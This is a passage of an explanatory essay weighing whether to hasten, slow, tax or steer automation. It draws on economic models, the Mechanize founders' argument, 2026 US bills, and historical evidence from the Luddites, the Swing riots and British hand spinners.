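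Danaher argues that the way work is arranged harms most workers, though he doesn't claim that work is bad by its nature. Each worker and employer may act sensibly and still help produce this arrangement, and changing jobs doesn't free anyone from it. He thinks automation could free people from it if governments also redistributed income.

Stronger unions and better labour laws might solve many of the same problems without abolishing jobs. Spencer argues that opponents of work overlook the possibility of making it fulfilling, and doubts that machines alone will bring much free time. Between 1870 and 1998, output per hour rose 15-fold in the United States, while hours per worker fell by little more than half, so the average worker produced about seven times as much in a year. Most of the potential leisure was used to produce more instead. Spencer blames advertising and workers' weak bargaining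 position, though many people may simply have preferred the goods to the time off. Either way, a society that wants more leisure has to choose it, and Spencer thinks workers will get that choice only if they own a share of the machines.

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, goes further and says people should hasten their own obsolescence at work. But he wants to limit automation in the rest of life, where he fears it will deprive people of achievements, expose them to manipulation, and leave them passive. He would prefer people to pursue their goals in virtual worlds. Speeding up automation at work while limiting it elsewhere would be difficult, because the same machines can be used in both. An AI system that replaces professional astronomers would probably also discover comets before amateurs could.

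### Mechanize's argument for full automation

IPPR says that "technology is not destiny". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, say that, to a first approximation, it is. They founded Mechanize, which sells training environments, simulated workplaces in which AI laboratories train their systems to do jobs. Their essay ends with an invitation to apply for work at the company. They have an obvious interest in persuading engineers, but their argument deserves an answer on its merits. It runs as follows:

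1. People discover technologies in a largely fixed order, each soon after it becomes possible.
2. Societies cannot forgo a technology that gives its users quick and overwhelming advantages.
3. AI agents that replace workers will outcompete AI tools that assist them, so machines will eventually do practically every job.
4. The benefits of full automation exceed its costs.
5. People should therefore hasten it.

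Their evidence for a fixed order is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, cities with street grids, currency and tax officials, much as in Spain.

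These cases show that a technology seldom depends on one inventor. People would have had telephones without Bell, but that does not mean a whole society has no choice, because Bell and Gray lived in the same country, under the same patent law, and hoped to sell to the same customers. The sample is also biased, since nobody can list the possible technologies that no society pursued.

The essay includes the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at independently. Drago's title, *Technocalvinism*, compares the essay's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although handcarts would have been useful. Mexico has wheeled transport now, but if a technology's eventual arrival always counts in favour of the theory, no evidence could count against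 it. Similarities that took thousands of years to develop are also weak evidence about whether a country can delay a technology for twenty years.

### Can societies refuse a useful technology?

Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that societies have restricted, nuclear power and human cloning. They say the United States was able to nearly stop building nuclear power plants because coal, gas and other sources could do the same job at a similar cost. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been possible for only about one generation. To test what happens when a technology has no substitute, they use nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also mention strong encryption, which the American government tried to restrict in the 1990s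 before giving up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

The nuclear example supports their argument less than it seems to. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than 180 do not, and stockpiles are far smaller than at their Cold War peak. Many countries without the weapons rely on an ally's, so they have not entirely given up the advantage. Even so, for decades governments have controlled who owns the most powerful weapons in existence and how many they have.

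Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had an enormous advantage, but governments and investors paid for wind and solar power before they were competitive, and greater production then brought down the cost without a ban on coal. A government could try the same approach with AI by supporting tools that assist workers until those tools can compete without help. The comparison is imperfect because a solar panel and a coal plant both produce electricity, whereas an assistant that needs a human and an agent that does not may differ permanently in cost.

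Competition between countries and companies is the strongest support for the claim that nobody can hold back, but the pressure to compete depends partly on what people believe. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), written before the Mechanize essay, warns that if AI that matches human abilities does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. A government that expects its rivals to race will race too, and its rivals will take that as proof that they were right.

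Fisher and Severini also distinguish between calling such AI likely and calling it inevitable. Calling it inevitable requires certainty that machines can be intelligent, that past patterns of progress will continue, and that progress will keep accelerating. Rapid advances in AI have since made some of their technical doubts less persuasive, and Barnett and his co-founders rely more on competition than on any particular growth curve. But the distinction still matters, because a government can reasonably spend money on changing an outcome that is only 90 per cent likely.

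### Agents against assistants

Barnett and colleagues argue that agents will outcompete tools that assist workers, and they illustrate this with two ways of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner helps a human cleaner, but the cleaner still has to be there. A robot does the whole job, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If a tool makes each of 100 cleaners twice as fast, the firm can clean as much as 200 cleaners could without it. To clean more than that, it needs better tools or more people, whereas a firm with robots needs only more robots.

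Drago thinks assistants could remain competitive for a long time. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building personal AI systems that learn what an individual knows and work on their behalf, so he too has a commercial interest. He expects huge demand from workers who want to keep up with machines, and he argues that more customers should mean faster improvement, as happened with solar panels. He also hopes that specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could deliver many of the benefits without replacing everyone.

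He admits he cannot guarantee any of this. His argument also relied on agents being weak in 2025, and they have improved greatly since. Personal systems have a further problem, because once a model has learned what an experienced worker knows, an employer might prefer to rent the model. The Mechanize founders probably have the better argument on the narrow question of which will eventually be cheaper for most tasks.

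Firms do not always adopt the cheaper option, however. Taxes, subsidies and liability law all change what a machine costs its buyer, as in the supermarket example. According to IPPR, whether firms adopt a machine that already works depends partly on regulation, public acceptance and the balance of power between workers and owners. A country that discouraged agents might grow more slowly than its neighbours. Whether it would have to change its policy depends on how much more slowly it grew and whether its neighbours had agreed to similar rules.

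### Does "eventually" mean "sooner"?

Even if full automation is inevitable, it does not follow that anyone should hurry. The residents of a coastal town that is certain to lose its land to the sea would still benefit from another thirty years in which to move. Inevitability rules out avoiding full automation forever, but it leaves the choice of when and how it happens.

Barnett and colleagues accept that this choice exists, since they write that delay may be possible and ask engineers to help speed up automation. Their position is consistent if they mean the outcome is fixed but its timing is not. But if hiring more engineers can bring that outcome sooner, other decisions can delay it.

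In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay, Keller accepts most of its determinism but rejects its conclusion. Keller believes that the way a society produces things largely determines its character, and that Britain's empire was bound to break up. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if the breakup was inevitable, how it happened made a great difference to the people who lived through it. Keller thinks a faster transition to AI would increase the risks by leaving less time to prepare.

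The case for haste therefore depends on the claim that the benefits outweigh the harms, which the essay covers in a few sentences. It predicts material abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. It does not weigh these benefits against any specific harm, though Barnett had done so in an earlier article. Drago quotes that article's estimate that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett does not conclude that people would starve, and another Mechanize essay, *Life after work*, argues that they could live on government support, investments and charity.

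A rough calculation shows when delaying full automation would be a mistake. About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would quickly prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Suppose also that a badly prepared transition might lead to a permanent catastrophe as bad as the death of all 8 billion people now alive. A year of preparation would then be justified if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion). The extra year would be much harder to justify if the worst likely outcome were ten years of high unemployment followed by recovery.

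All of these numbers are guesses, and giving weight to future generations would change them a great deal. But they show that the case for haste depends on the cures coming soon after automation, without years of waiting for clinical trials. It also depends on the cures requiring the automation of nearly every job, since specialised systems like AlphaFold might provide many cures sooner and with less upheaval. Finally, it depends on the extra time doing little to make the transition safer.

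Barnett and his co-founders could best reply by dropping the claim that automation is inevitable and arguing only that waiting does harm. People are dying now of diseases that faster research might cure, while the benefit of an extra year to prepare is uncertain. Governments rarely prepare for problems that voters cannot yet see, so they might waste the time. If only the more careful countries slowed down, the less careful ones would also take the lead. Even Keller accepts much of this, admitting that children will die because of delay and opposing a unilateral halt to American AI development.

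This is a serious argument, but it conflicts with the founders' reassurance about how people would live without wages. If governments are too slow to use an extra year, they are unlikely to build a system that supports nearly everyone in even less time.

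## The case for resisting, slowing or steering automation

Stopping a machine, slowing its spread and steering invention towards tools that raise demand for workers are different aims. For example, supermarket cashiers could demand a ban on self-checkout tills, a tax to slow their installation, or public funding for tools that let cashiers offer customers something new. The historical evidence is mostly about attempts to stop machines, but the best economic arguments are for slowing their spread or steering invention.

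### The Luddites and the Swing riots

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. War with Napoleon had brought high unemployment and high prices, and workers in each region attacked the machines that threatened their trade. In the Midlands they broke wide knitting frames that produced cheap, inferior goods. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, broke frames that did the same work. Weavers in the north-west attacked steam-powered looms.

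Many Luddites worked with machines every day. They objected to employers using machinery to get round the customs of the trade on pay and quality, not to the machinery itself. Some of their letters asked for higher minimum wages and an end to child labour. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called their method "collective bargaining by riot", because workers scattered across many small workshops could hardly organise a large strike.

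The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 prosecutors charged more than 60 men at York. Thirty were acquitted, but others were hanged or sent to penal colonies. The Luddites destroyed some machines and murdered one mill owner, but their raids did not keep the power loom out of weaving. Any delay they won was short, and they suffered far more for it than their employers did.

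Farm labourers may have achieved more. Threshing, the work of beating grain loose from its husks, supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. The riots involved more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

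Historians have also blamed the riots on a bad harvest, the strained system of poor relief, and news of revolution in France. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much the machines mattered. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm was for sale or a manufacturer was listing its customers. They added machines recorded in agricultural surveys, then compared where the machines were with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. Parishes with machines also had higher unemployment in winter (7.6 against 5.5 per cent), but not in summer, when nobody threshed.

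This comparison could understate the effect of machines on riots if farmers avoided buying them where they feared a riot, or overstate it if farmers bought them where labourers were already angry for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by their soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and the share of heavy clay in a parish predicts how much wheat its farmers grew. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, as one would expect if machines caused riots.

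Each additional machine was associated with about 0.4 more incidents in a parish in the simple comparison, and with more than six in the comparison based on soil. Part of this gap probably arises because the advertisements missed many machines, and incomplete data make a real effect look smaller. Caprettini and Voth found only about 600 machines in all of England and Wales, hardly more than rioters attacked in six months. But the larger estimate may also include the effect of anything else about wheat farming that made labourers more likely to riot. The evidence that machines caused unrest is good, but the number of riots per machine remains uncertain.

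Labourers rioted less in parishes near manufacturing towns, where they could find other work, and more where landowners had enclosed the common land. This supports Say's proposal to employ displaced workers on canals and roads, since people with another way to earn a living had less reason to break machines.

A special commission sentenced 252 people to death. Caprettini and Voth reported in the abstract of an earlier version, *Rage Against the Machines*, that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. They dropped this result from the published abstract, so it deserves less weight than the others. If the result is right, the rioters delayed the adoption of machines for a long time, but they may also have reduced invention of every kind in their districts.

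### The dockworkers' contract

Modern unions can legally bargain over machines. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents more than 85,000 American dockworkers, went on strike in October 2024 over pay and automation. According to EconoTimes' *2024 U.S. Port Strike Put Automation Ban Alongside Wage Talks*, the union wanted to bar automated systems from its members' ports. The strike lasted three days and stopped container traffic on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for the first time since the 1970s (Rojas, 2026, *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*). The contract that followed bans only cranes that operate without any human involvement.

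The dockworkers could win this because when the cranes stop, ships wait at the quay, others queue behind them, and each hour of delay costs more than the one before. Few workers have such power. When call-centre staff strike, for example, their company can often send the calls elsewhere.

The contract runs until 2030, so it delays unmanned cranes by about six years unless the union wins the same terms again. It may not protect many jobs even for that long. A terminal that replaced three crane drivers with one person supervising three cranes from an office would cut two-thirds of those jobs, even though each crane would still have a human supervisor. Shippers and their customers pay for any savings that terminals give up, and Noah Smith warned during the strike that the union's demands could harm the wider economy. The contract mostly helps existing dockworkers and does little for people who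 might have found work in businesses that depend on cheap shipping.

### Slowing automation to avoid layoffs

Every year, some workers in every occupation retire or move to other jobs. If employers automate no faster than workers leave, they don't have to dismiss anyone.

Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and 5 per cent of those remaining leave each year. If employers stop hiring, 95,000 remain after one year and 90,250 after two. The number falls to half after about 13.5 years, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 13.5 times is about 0.5. If employers want to halve the workforce sooner, they have to dismiss people:

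| Years taken to halve the workforce | Workers who leave anyway | Layoffs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14,000 | 36,000 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 27,000 |
| 8 | 34,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 13.5 | 50,000 | 0 |

The table assumes that all the layoffs come at the end of the period. Spreading them out requires slightly more, because some of the people dismissed early would have left anyway. The result also depends on how quickly workers leave. Through departures alone, the workforce halves in a little over eight years at 8 per cent a year, and in almost 23 years at 3 per cent. Workers who see few openings elsewhere tend to keep their jobs, so the rate may drop just when employers are relying on it. Young people who trained for the occupation still find it closed to them, though nobody counts them as laid off.

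The main objection to waiting is the lost output. Suppose machines save $20,000 a year for each worker they replace. Halving the workforce through departures alone, instead of cutting it steadily over three years, would leave people doing about 224,000 more years of work that machines could have done. The lost savings would be $4.5 billion, or about $120,000 for each layoff avoided. If machines saved only $2,000 per worker, as with the more expensive supermarket scanner, avoiding a layoff would cost about $12,000. Slowing automation is therefore much easier to justify when machines are only slightly cheaper than people. If they are far cheaper, it is a poor choice unless a layoff does the worker enormous harm.

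Foreign competition is another problem for slowing automation. If one country's factories automate over 13 years and another's do so in three, the slower factories may lose their customers, and their workers would then lose their jobs without the benefit of cheaper goods. Ricardo and Say both made this argument about British and French machines. It applies best to goods that are easy to ship and services that companies can buy online, and hardly applies to supermarket tills, bus driving or hospital care, where a rival abroad cannot easily serve the same customers. A government could slow automation in these local services on its own, but in export industries it would probably need an agreement with its main competitors.

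### Why firms might automate too quickly

Cochrane asked anyone who wants to regulate AI to identify a market failure first. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) identify one in *Inefficient Automation*. Workers who lose their jobs to a machine often earn little until they retrain or find other work. They would like to borrow against their later earnings, but lenders are reluctant, so a thousand dollars in the first year is worth much more to these workers than it is in the tenth.

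A firm deciding whether to automate compares its costs and profits at the market rate of interest. It has no reason to consider that its machines lower some workers' incomes when those workers can't borrow. A tax that slows automation raises their incomes in the early years, when they need money most. Beraja and Zorzi show that such a tax can make the economy more efficient, which gives even a government that doesn't care about inequality a reason to use it. In the simplest version of their model, combining the tax with help for workers changing jobs makes displaced workers better off and leaves everyone else no worse off.

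They then fitted a more realistic version of the model to American data, including unemployment benefits and income tax. Half of the automation takes place within 16 years without intervention, and within 22 years under the best policy. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25, so it delays automation but does not reduce it in the long run. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80 per cent rise in consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations 0.08 per cent.

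Beraja and Zorzi estimate the overall gain from slowing automation at 0.20 per cent, down from 4 per cent in an earlier draft. They still argue that firms automate too quickly, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on details about which reasonable economists could disagree.

It also assumes that the government can't give displaced workers enough money to get by. If it could, it should do that and let firms automate at their own pace. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the average affected worker would need about $20,000 to gain as much from cash as from the tax. For the 36,000 people laid off in the three-year example, that comes to about $720 million. Across the whole economy, the bill would far exceed what the United States sets aside for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Cash would still be the better policy in a country willing to pay it, so the case for slowing automation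 is strongest where voters or legislators are unwilling.

### How large a robot tax?

Other economists justify a tax on robots by its effect on inequality. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which people choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and can never switch. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so the wage gap between them widens. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it is too generous to people on low incomes, a well-paid engineer can work a few hours a week and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the pre-tax wage gap, which makes this less tempting and lets the government help routine workers more.

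The best robot tax in this model is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next and 0.6 per cent in the third. After that it is zero, because the workers who chose their occupations before the robots came have retired. The tax protects people who can no longer change occupation, and its removal gives young people a reason to choose non-routine work. Rebelo and colleagues admit that a government would find this plan hard to stick to. Each decade would bring new routine workers who needed help, and the government would want to extend the tax.

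Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that people with the same income must pay the same income tax, whatever their job. They start from measurements of how robots have changed wages at different income levels, rather than modelling how robots and workers divide up tasks. Their draft suggested a tax of 3.78 to 6.42 per cent. The range in the published version was 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*. Werning told Dizikes that people who imagine a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

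Costinot and Werning also found that the robot tax may need to fall as robots spread, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot affects wages less than earlier ones did. In a working paper, they showed that technological progress is always welcome in their model, even when the government has few ways to share the gains. This is a strong argument against banning machines, though it assumes a government that is trying to share those gains. The wage effects were measured mainly for industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007, and AI could affect different workers' wages.

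A robot tax needs a legal definition of a robot, and these models don't supply a usable one. Rebelo and colleagues count as a robot anything that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine ones. By that definition a spreadsheet is a robot, since it replaces bookkeepers and helps accountants. A tax inspector would have to decide, for every program a company uses, whose work it replaces. A narrower definition would make the tax easier to enforce but also easier to avoid, because a firm taxed on mechanical arms could buy software or another kind of machine instead.

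In taxing automation, governments have usually targeted one type of machine or one existing tax break. Beraja and Zorzi mention that Nevada taxes autonomous vehicles and that Geneva's cantonal parliament proposed a tax on automated cashiers. South Korea reduced a tax credit for investment in automation. Cutting a tax break is probably easiest, because officials have already defined the equipment it covers.

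### Tax codes that favour machines

A government may not need a special tax on robots if its existing taxes push firms towards automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxes labour income at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. They put the rate on software and equipment at about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

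Taxing labour more heavily than machines can make it profitable to buy a wasteful machine. Suppose a worker would do a job for $70,000 after tax. With a tax of 30 per cent, the employer has to pay $100,000. A machine that costs $90,000 then saves the employer $10,000, but it uses $90,000 worth of resources to replace work that somebody would have done for $70,000. The other $30,000 the employer would have paid for the worker was tax, which the government now has to raise elsewhere.

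Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, and that moving to them would raise employment by 4 per cent. They would tax labour less because other problems in the labour market, such as wages that stay too high for everyone who wants a job to find one, already keep employment too low. They estimate that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labour does. If taxing capital led investors to save much less than this estimate implies, or to move their money abroad, the best tax on capital would be lower.

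If politicians won't change the main tax rates, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a tax of 10.15 per cent on automation alone. Firms would then automate a task only if the machine cut its cost by more than that. In the supermarket example, the tax would stop the scanner that costs $98,000 a year but not the one that costs $20,000. They estimate that the tax would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. A general tax on capital would be less precise, because it would also raise the cost of equipment that doesn't replace anyone, such as a better furnace in a steelworks. They would also combine a higher automation tax with a slightly lower tax on other capital.

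The automation tax has the same problem of definition, since officials would have to identify which machines take over tasks from people. Taxing labour and equipment at closer rates avoids that problem, and people who would otherwise leave automation alone could support it as a way to remove a distortion. They would probably prefer to do this by cutting the tax on labour, and the government would then have to raise the lost revenue elsewhere.

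### Steering invention towards workers

Steering is meant to affect which technologies inventors develop, whereas taxes on machines mostly affect which existing ones firms buy. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, give the examples of navigation systems, which let someone who doesn't know a city work there as a driver, and self-driving cars, which make the driver unnecessary.

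They ask which inventions a government should favour if it cares about poorer workers but can't transfer money to them. An invention is better for workers if it makes their labour more valuable, if the workers it helps are poor, and if it lowers the price of goods that poor people buy. It helps less if customers won't buy much more when the price falls, as Bessen's formula shows. They also find, surprisingly, that when production needs both workers and machines, inventions that make machines more productive can raise wages more than inventions that make workers more productive. Better machines leave each worker with more to do, whereas making every worker twice as fast has much the same effect as doubling the number of workers.

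Korinek and Stiglitz also describe how firms can choose the wrong technology. If skilled workers can demand high pay because nobody else can do their job, their employer gains from a technology that makes them easy to replace, even if it is less efficient than the old method. Part of the firm's saving then comes from lower pay rather than from using fewer resources.

A government can steer automation through the research it funds, patent rules, and taxes or subsidies for particular innovations. Korinek and Stiglitz also hope that unions will bargain over technology and that entrepreneurs who want to do good will consider workers when they decide what to build. But Smith's doubts about predicting which inventions will help workers apply to Korinek and Stiglitz's own example, navigation systems. These helped new drivers, but in doing so they reduced the value of the street knowledge that experienced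 taxi drivers had spent years acquiring. Public research funding is probably the safest tool, because the government has to choose what to fund anyway, and a bad choice doesn't prevent anyone else from working on the alternative.

Steering can also help for only a limited time. In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) found that the benefits of steering grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but shrink beyond a certain point. Once machines can do most work very cheaply, holding them back to keep people employed costs too much, and the government should concentrate on redistributing income. Steering also does less good in countries with efficient safety nets. It suits a period in which labour still earns a good part of national income, so supporters who expect full automation can't rely on it.

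### Proposals in Congress

American politicians proposed measures of all these kinds in 2026. The most restrictive came from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Cappelletti (2026) reported on 23 September, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that their bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, mainly because they fear that people will lose control of such systems, but it would also slow automation. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress,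 and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

Casar also introduced a bill with Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee to tax large AI companies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of the tokens (the small units into which AI models divide text) they process or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services, whichever was more. These rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5 per cent and increase as it rose above that level. The money would pay for jobs in construction, child care and care for the elderly.

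Tokens are easier to count than robots, but a tax on them would apply equally to an AI system that helps a nurse and one that replaces a clerk, so it would slow the use of AI generally without steering it. According to the column *Free Exchange*, both robot taxes and token taxes would push investment away from automation and so hurt growth. Supporters reply that these taxes would encourage inventions that involve people more. At a tax rate of 2 or 3 per cent, neither effect is likely to be large.

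Linking the tax to unemployment would spare Congress from having to agree on a response in the middle of a crisis. But the unemployment rate is a poor trigger. It rises in any recession, so AI companies could face a higher tax because of a banking crisis. It also falls when people give up looking for work, so the tax might stay low while AI pushed people out of the labour force. Using the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would avoid the second problem, but not the first.

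Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has also called for taxes on tokens and robots. He says that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", and estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues support this. He also says that governments will need new revenue when fewer people pay income tax. Rebelo and colleagues disagree, because in their model automation increases total output and tax revenue with it. Gates could reply that revenue will rise only if governments collect enough from profits and capital, which the United States currently taxes lightly.

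Sanders and Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, want to share the gains from automation as shorter hours. In early September they reintroduced a bill that would lower the standard working week from 40 to 32 hours over four years (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). Employers could still ask for longer weeks but would owe overtime, and they could not cut weekly pay to make up for the change. The sociologist Juliet Schor estimates that higher productivity from AI could let 35 million Americans move to a 32-hour week within ten years.

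The bill could speed up automation by raising the hourly cost of labour. A worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours costs the employer $25 an hour. At the same pay for 32 hours, the cost rises to $31.25, so a machine that does the work for $28 an hour would become cheaper than the worker. That is a serious problem if the bill is meant to share out a fixed amount of work, the reasoning Schloss criticised in 1891. If the aim is to give people more free time, faster automation is not a reason to reject the bill, since productivity has to rise for shorter weeks to be affordable.

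Other proposals would do little to stop or slow the technology. Sanders would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in the companies. The measures with support from both parties mostly concern information and training. Two Republican and two Democratic senators want better official records of layoffs in which AI played a substantial part, and a study of rapid retraining. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee a company trains to use AI. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

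## Did past machines cause lasting unemployment?

Economists who expect displaced workers to find new jobs often cite the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over work that had employed hundreds of thousands of people, yet Britain did not end up with a permanently idle population. Mokyr and colleagues make the best-known case for this reading. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they write that there is "scant evidence of widespread, long-term idle labour" from the period, although some economists of the time feared it.

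They give several reasons. Workers and reformers complained about long hours and child labour in the mills, which would be strange if work had been scarce. Machines could replace muscle and dexterity but could not read, compare or decide, so factories still needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new industries, and the children of hand-loom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators. By the late nineteenth century most economists had stopped worrying. Arthur Hadley, later president of Yale, observed in 1896 that employment had grown noticeably in the trades where machinery had improved most.

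Mokyr and colleagues think the pessimists have a stronger case on wages than on unemployment. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The complaints about long hours came from factory districts, and a child in a Manchester mill could work to exhaustion while women in a Suffolk village had no work. The economists' lack of interest in the 1890s suggests that the problem had passed by then, but it isn't evidence about the 1820s. Nobody collected national unemployment figures during the Industrial Revolution, so the absence of idle workers from official statistics doesn't show that there were none.

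### Hand spinning

Before the machines, women spun wool, cotton and flax into yarn on spinning wheels, mostly at home. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider's summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, estimates that about 700,000 people did this work around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. His earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that it employed up to 20 per cent of women and children. Spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside farming. Women could fit it around other jobs, and it might be their only way to earn money in the months when farms had no work for them.

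Machines then quickly reduced the labour needed to make yarn. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson cite. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and mules with water or steam power cut it to 300 by about 1795. Workers destroyed some of the early machines in the 1770s. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced people, and this may be the first proposal for an automation tax.

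Without unemployment figures, Schneider tracked women's work through more than 200 written sources that describe the jobs available in particular places. The three most important are surveys. Arthur Young, a writer on agriculture, recorded local employment on a tour of England around 1770. Frederick Eden published a study of the poor in 1797. A royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of local relief for people in poverty, published parishes' replies to its questions in 1834. Schneider noted whether each place had regular work for women, irregular or seasonal work, or none, and then compared the three dates.

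Around 1770 women could find work in most places, and Young mentions spinning in more than half of them. Eden found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834 work was much scarcer. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Nineteen per cent, including some of the 34 per cent, said that work was seasonal. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

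These figures could mislead if Young visited busier places than those that replied in 1834, so Schneider also compared places that appear in both surveys. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, though in one it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. In 1834 none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than 20 per cent reported seasonal work.

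The percentages can't be converted into an unemployment rate because they are shares of parishes, and a village of 200 people counts as much as a town of 5,000. Whoever answered also had to judge what counted as "little work", and people writing to a commission on poor relief may have had reasons to stress hardship. Britain's population was growing fast, which could have made work scarcer with or without machines. A further difficulty is that Eden's survey found few problems in 1797, when machines had been spinning cotton for more than twenty years. The most likely explanation is that wool and flax were harder to mechanise, so hand spinners of those fibres lost their work later. But other causes could also have reduced work between 1797 and 1834.

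A rough count of jobs supports Schneider's conclusion. According to the 1851 census, the new textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider estimates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed some other kind of work. Some of them surely found it, but we can't tell from the sources how many.

Acemoglu and Johnson give a more positive account of the same machines. They write that protests against spinning machinery in the cotton districts died out after 1779 because cheap yarn created so much work for weavers that the trade soon absorbed the people it had displaced. The two accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different places. The number of hand-loom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, which was a large gain for Lancashire but small compared with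 the 700,000 spinners spread across Britain. A woman who had spun wool in Suffolk between harvests could not easily take up a loom near Manchester.

The shortage of work lasted about fifty years, from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s. Few of the women without work in 1834 can have been spinners who lost their jobs in the 1780s. Many must have been those spinners' daughters and granddaughters, who in earlier times would have learned to spin. The harm therefore lasted longer for villages than for any one worker.

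Many parishes reported that there was no work for women. Some scholars have argued that women left paid work in this period because they preferred housework or leisure, which may be true of some women but doesn't explain these reports. Schneider also suggests that the end of spinning helps to explain why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. This bolder claim is harder to test, because so much else changed for women over those 150 years.

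### Hand-loom weavers

Cheap yarn gave weavers about twenty good years. Between 1780 and 1800 a hand-loom weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings (480 old pence) for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. Then pay collapsed, as figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collected show:

| Cotton weaving in Britain | 1806 | 1820 | 1830–33 |
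|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 200,000–250,000 |
| Their weekly wage (old pence) | 240 | 99 | 75 |
| Power looms | very few | 14,150 | at least 100,000 |

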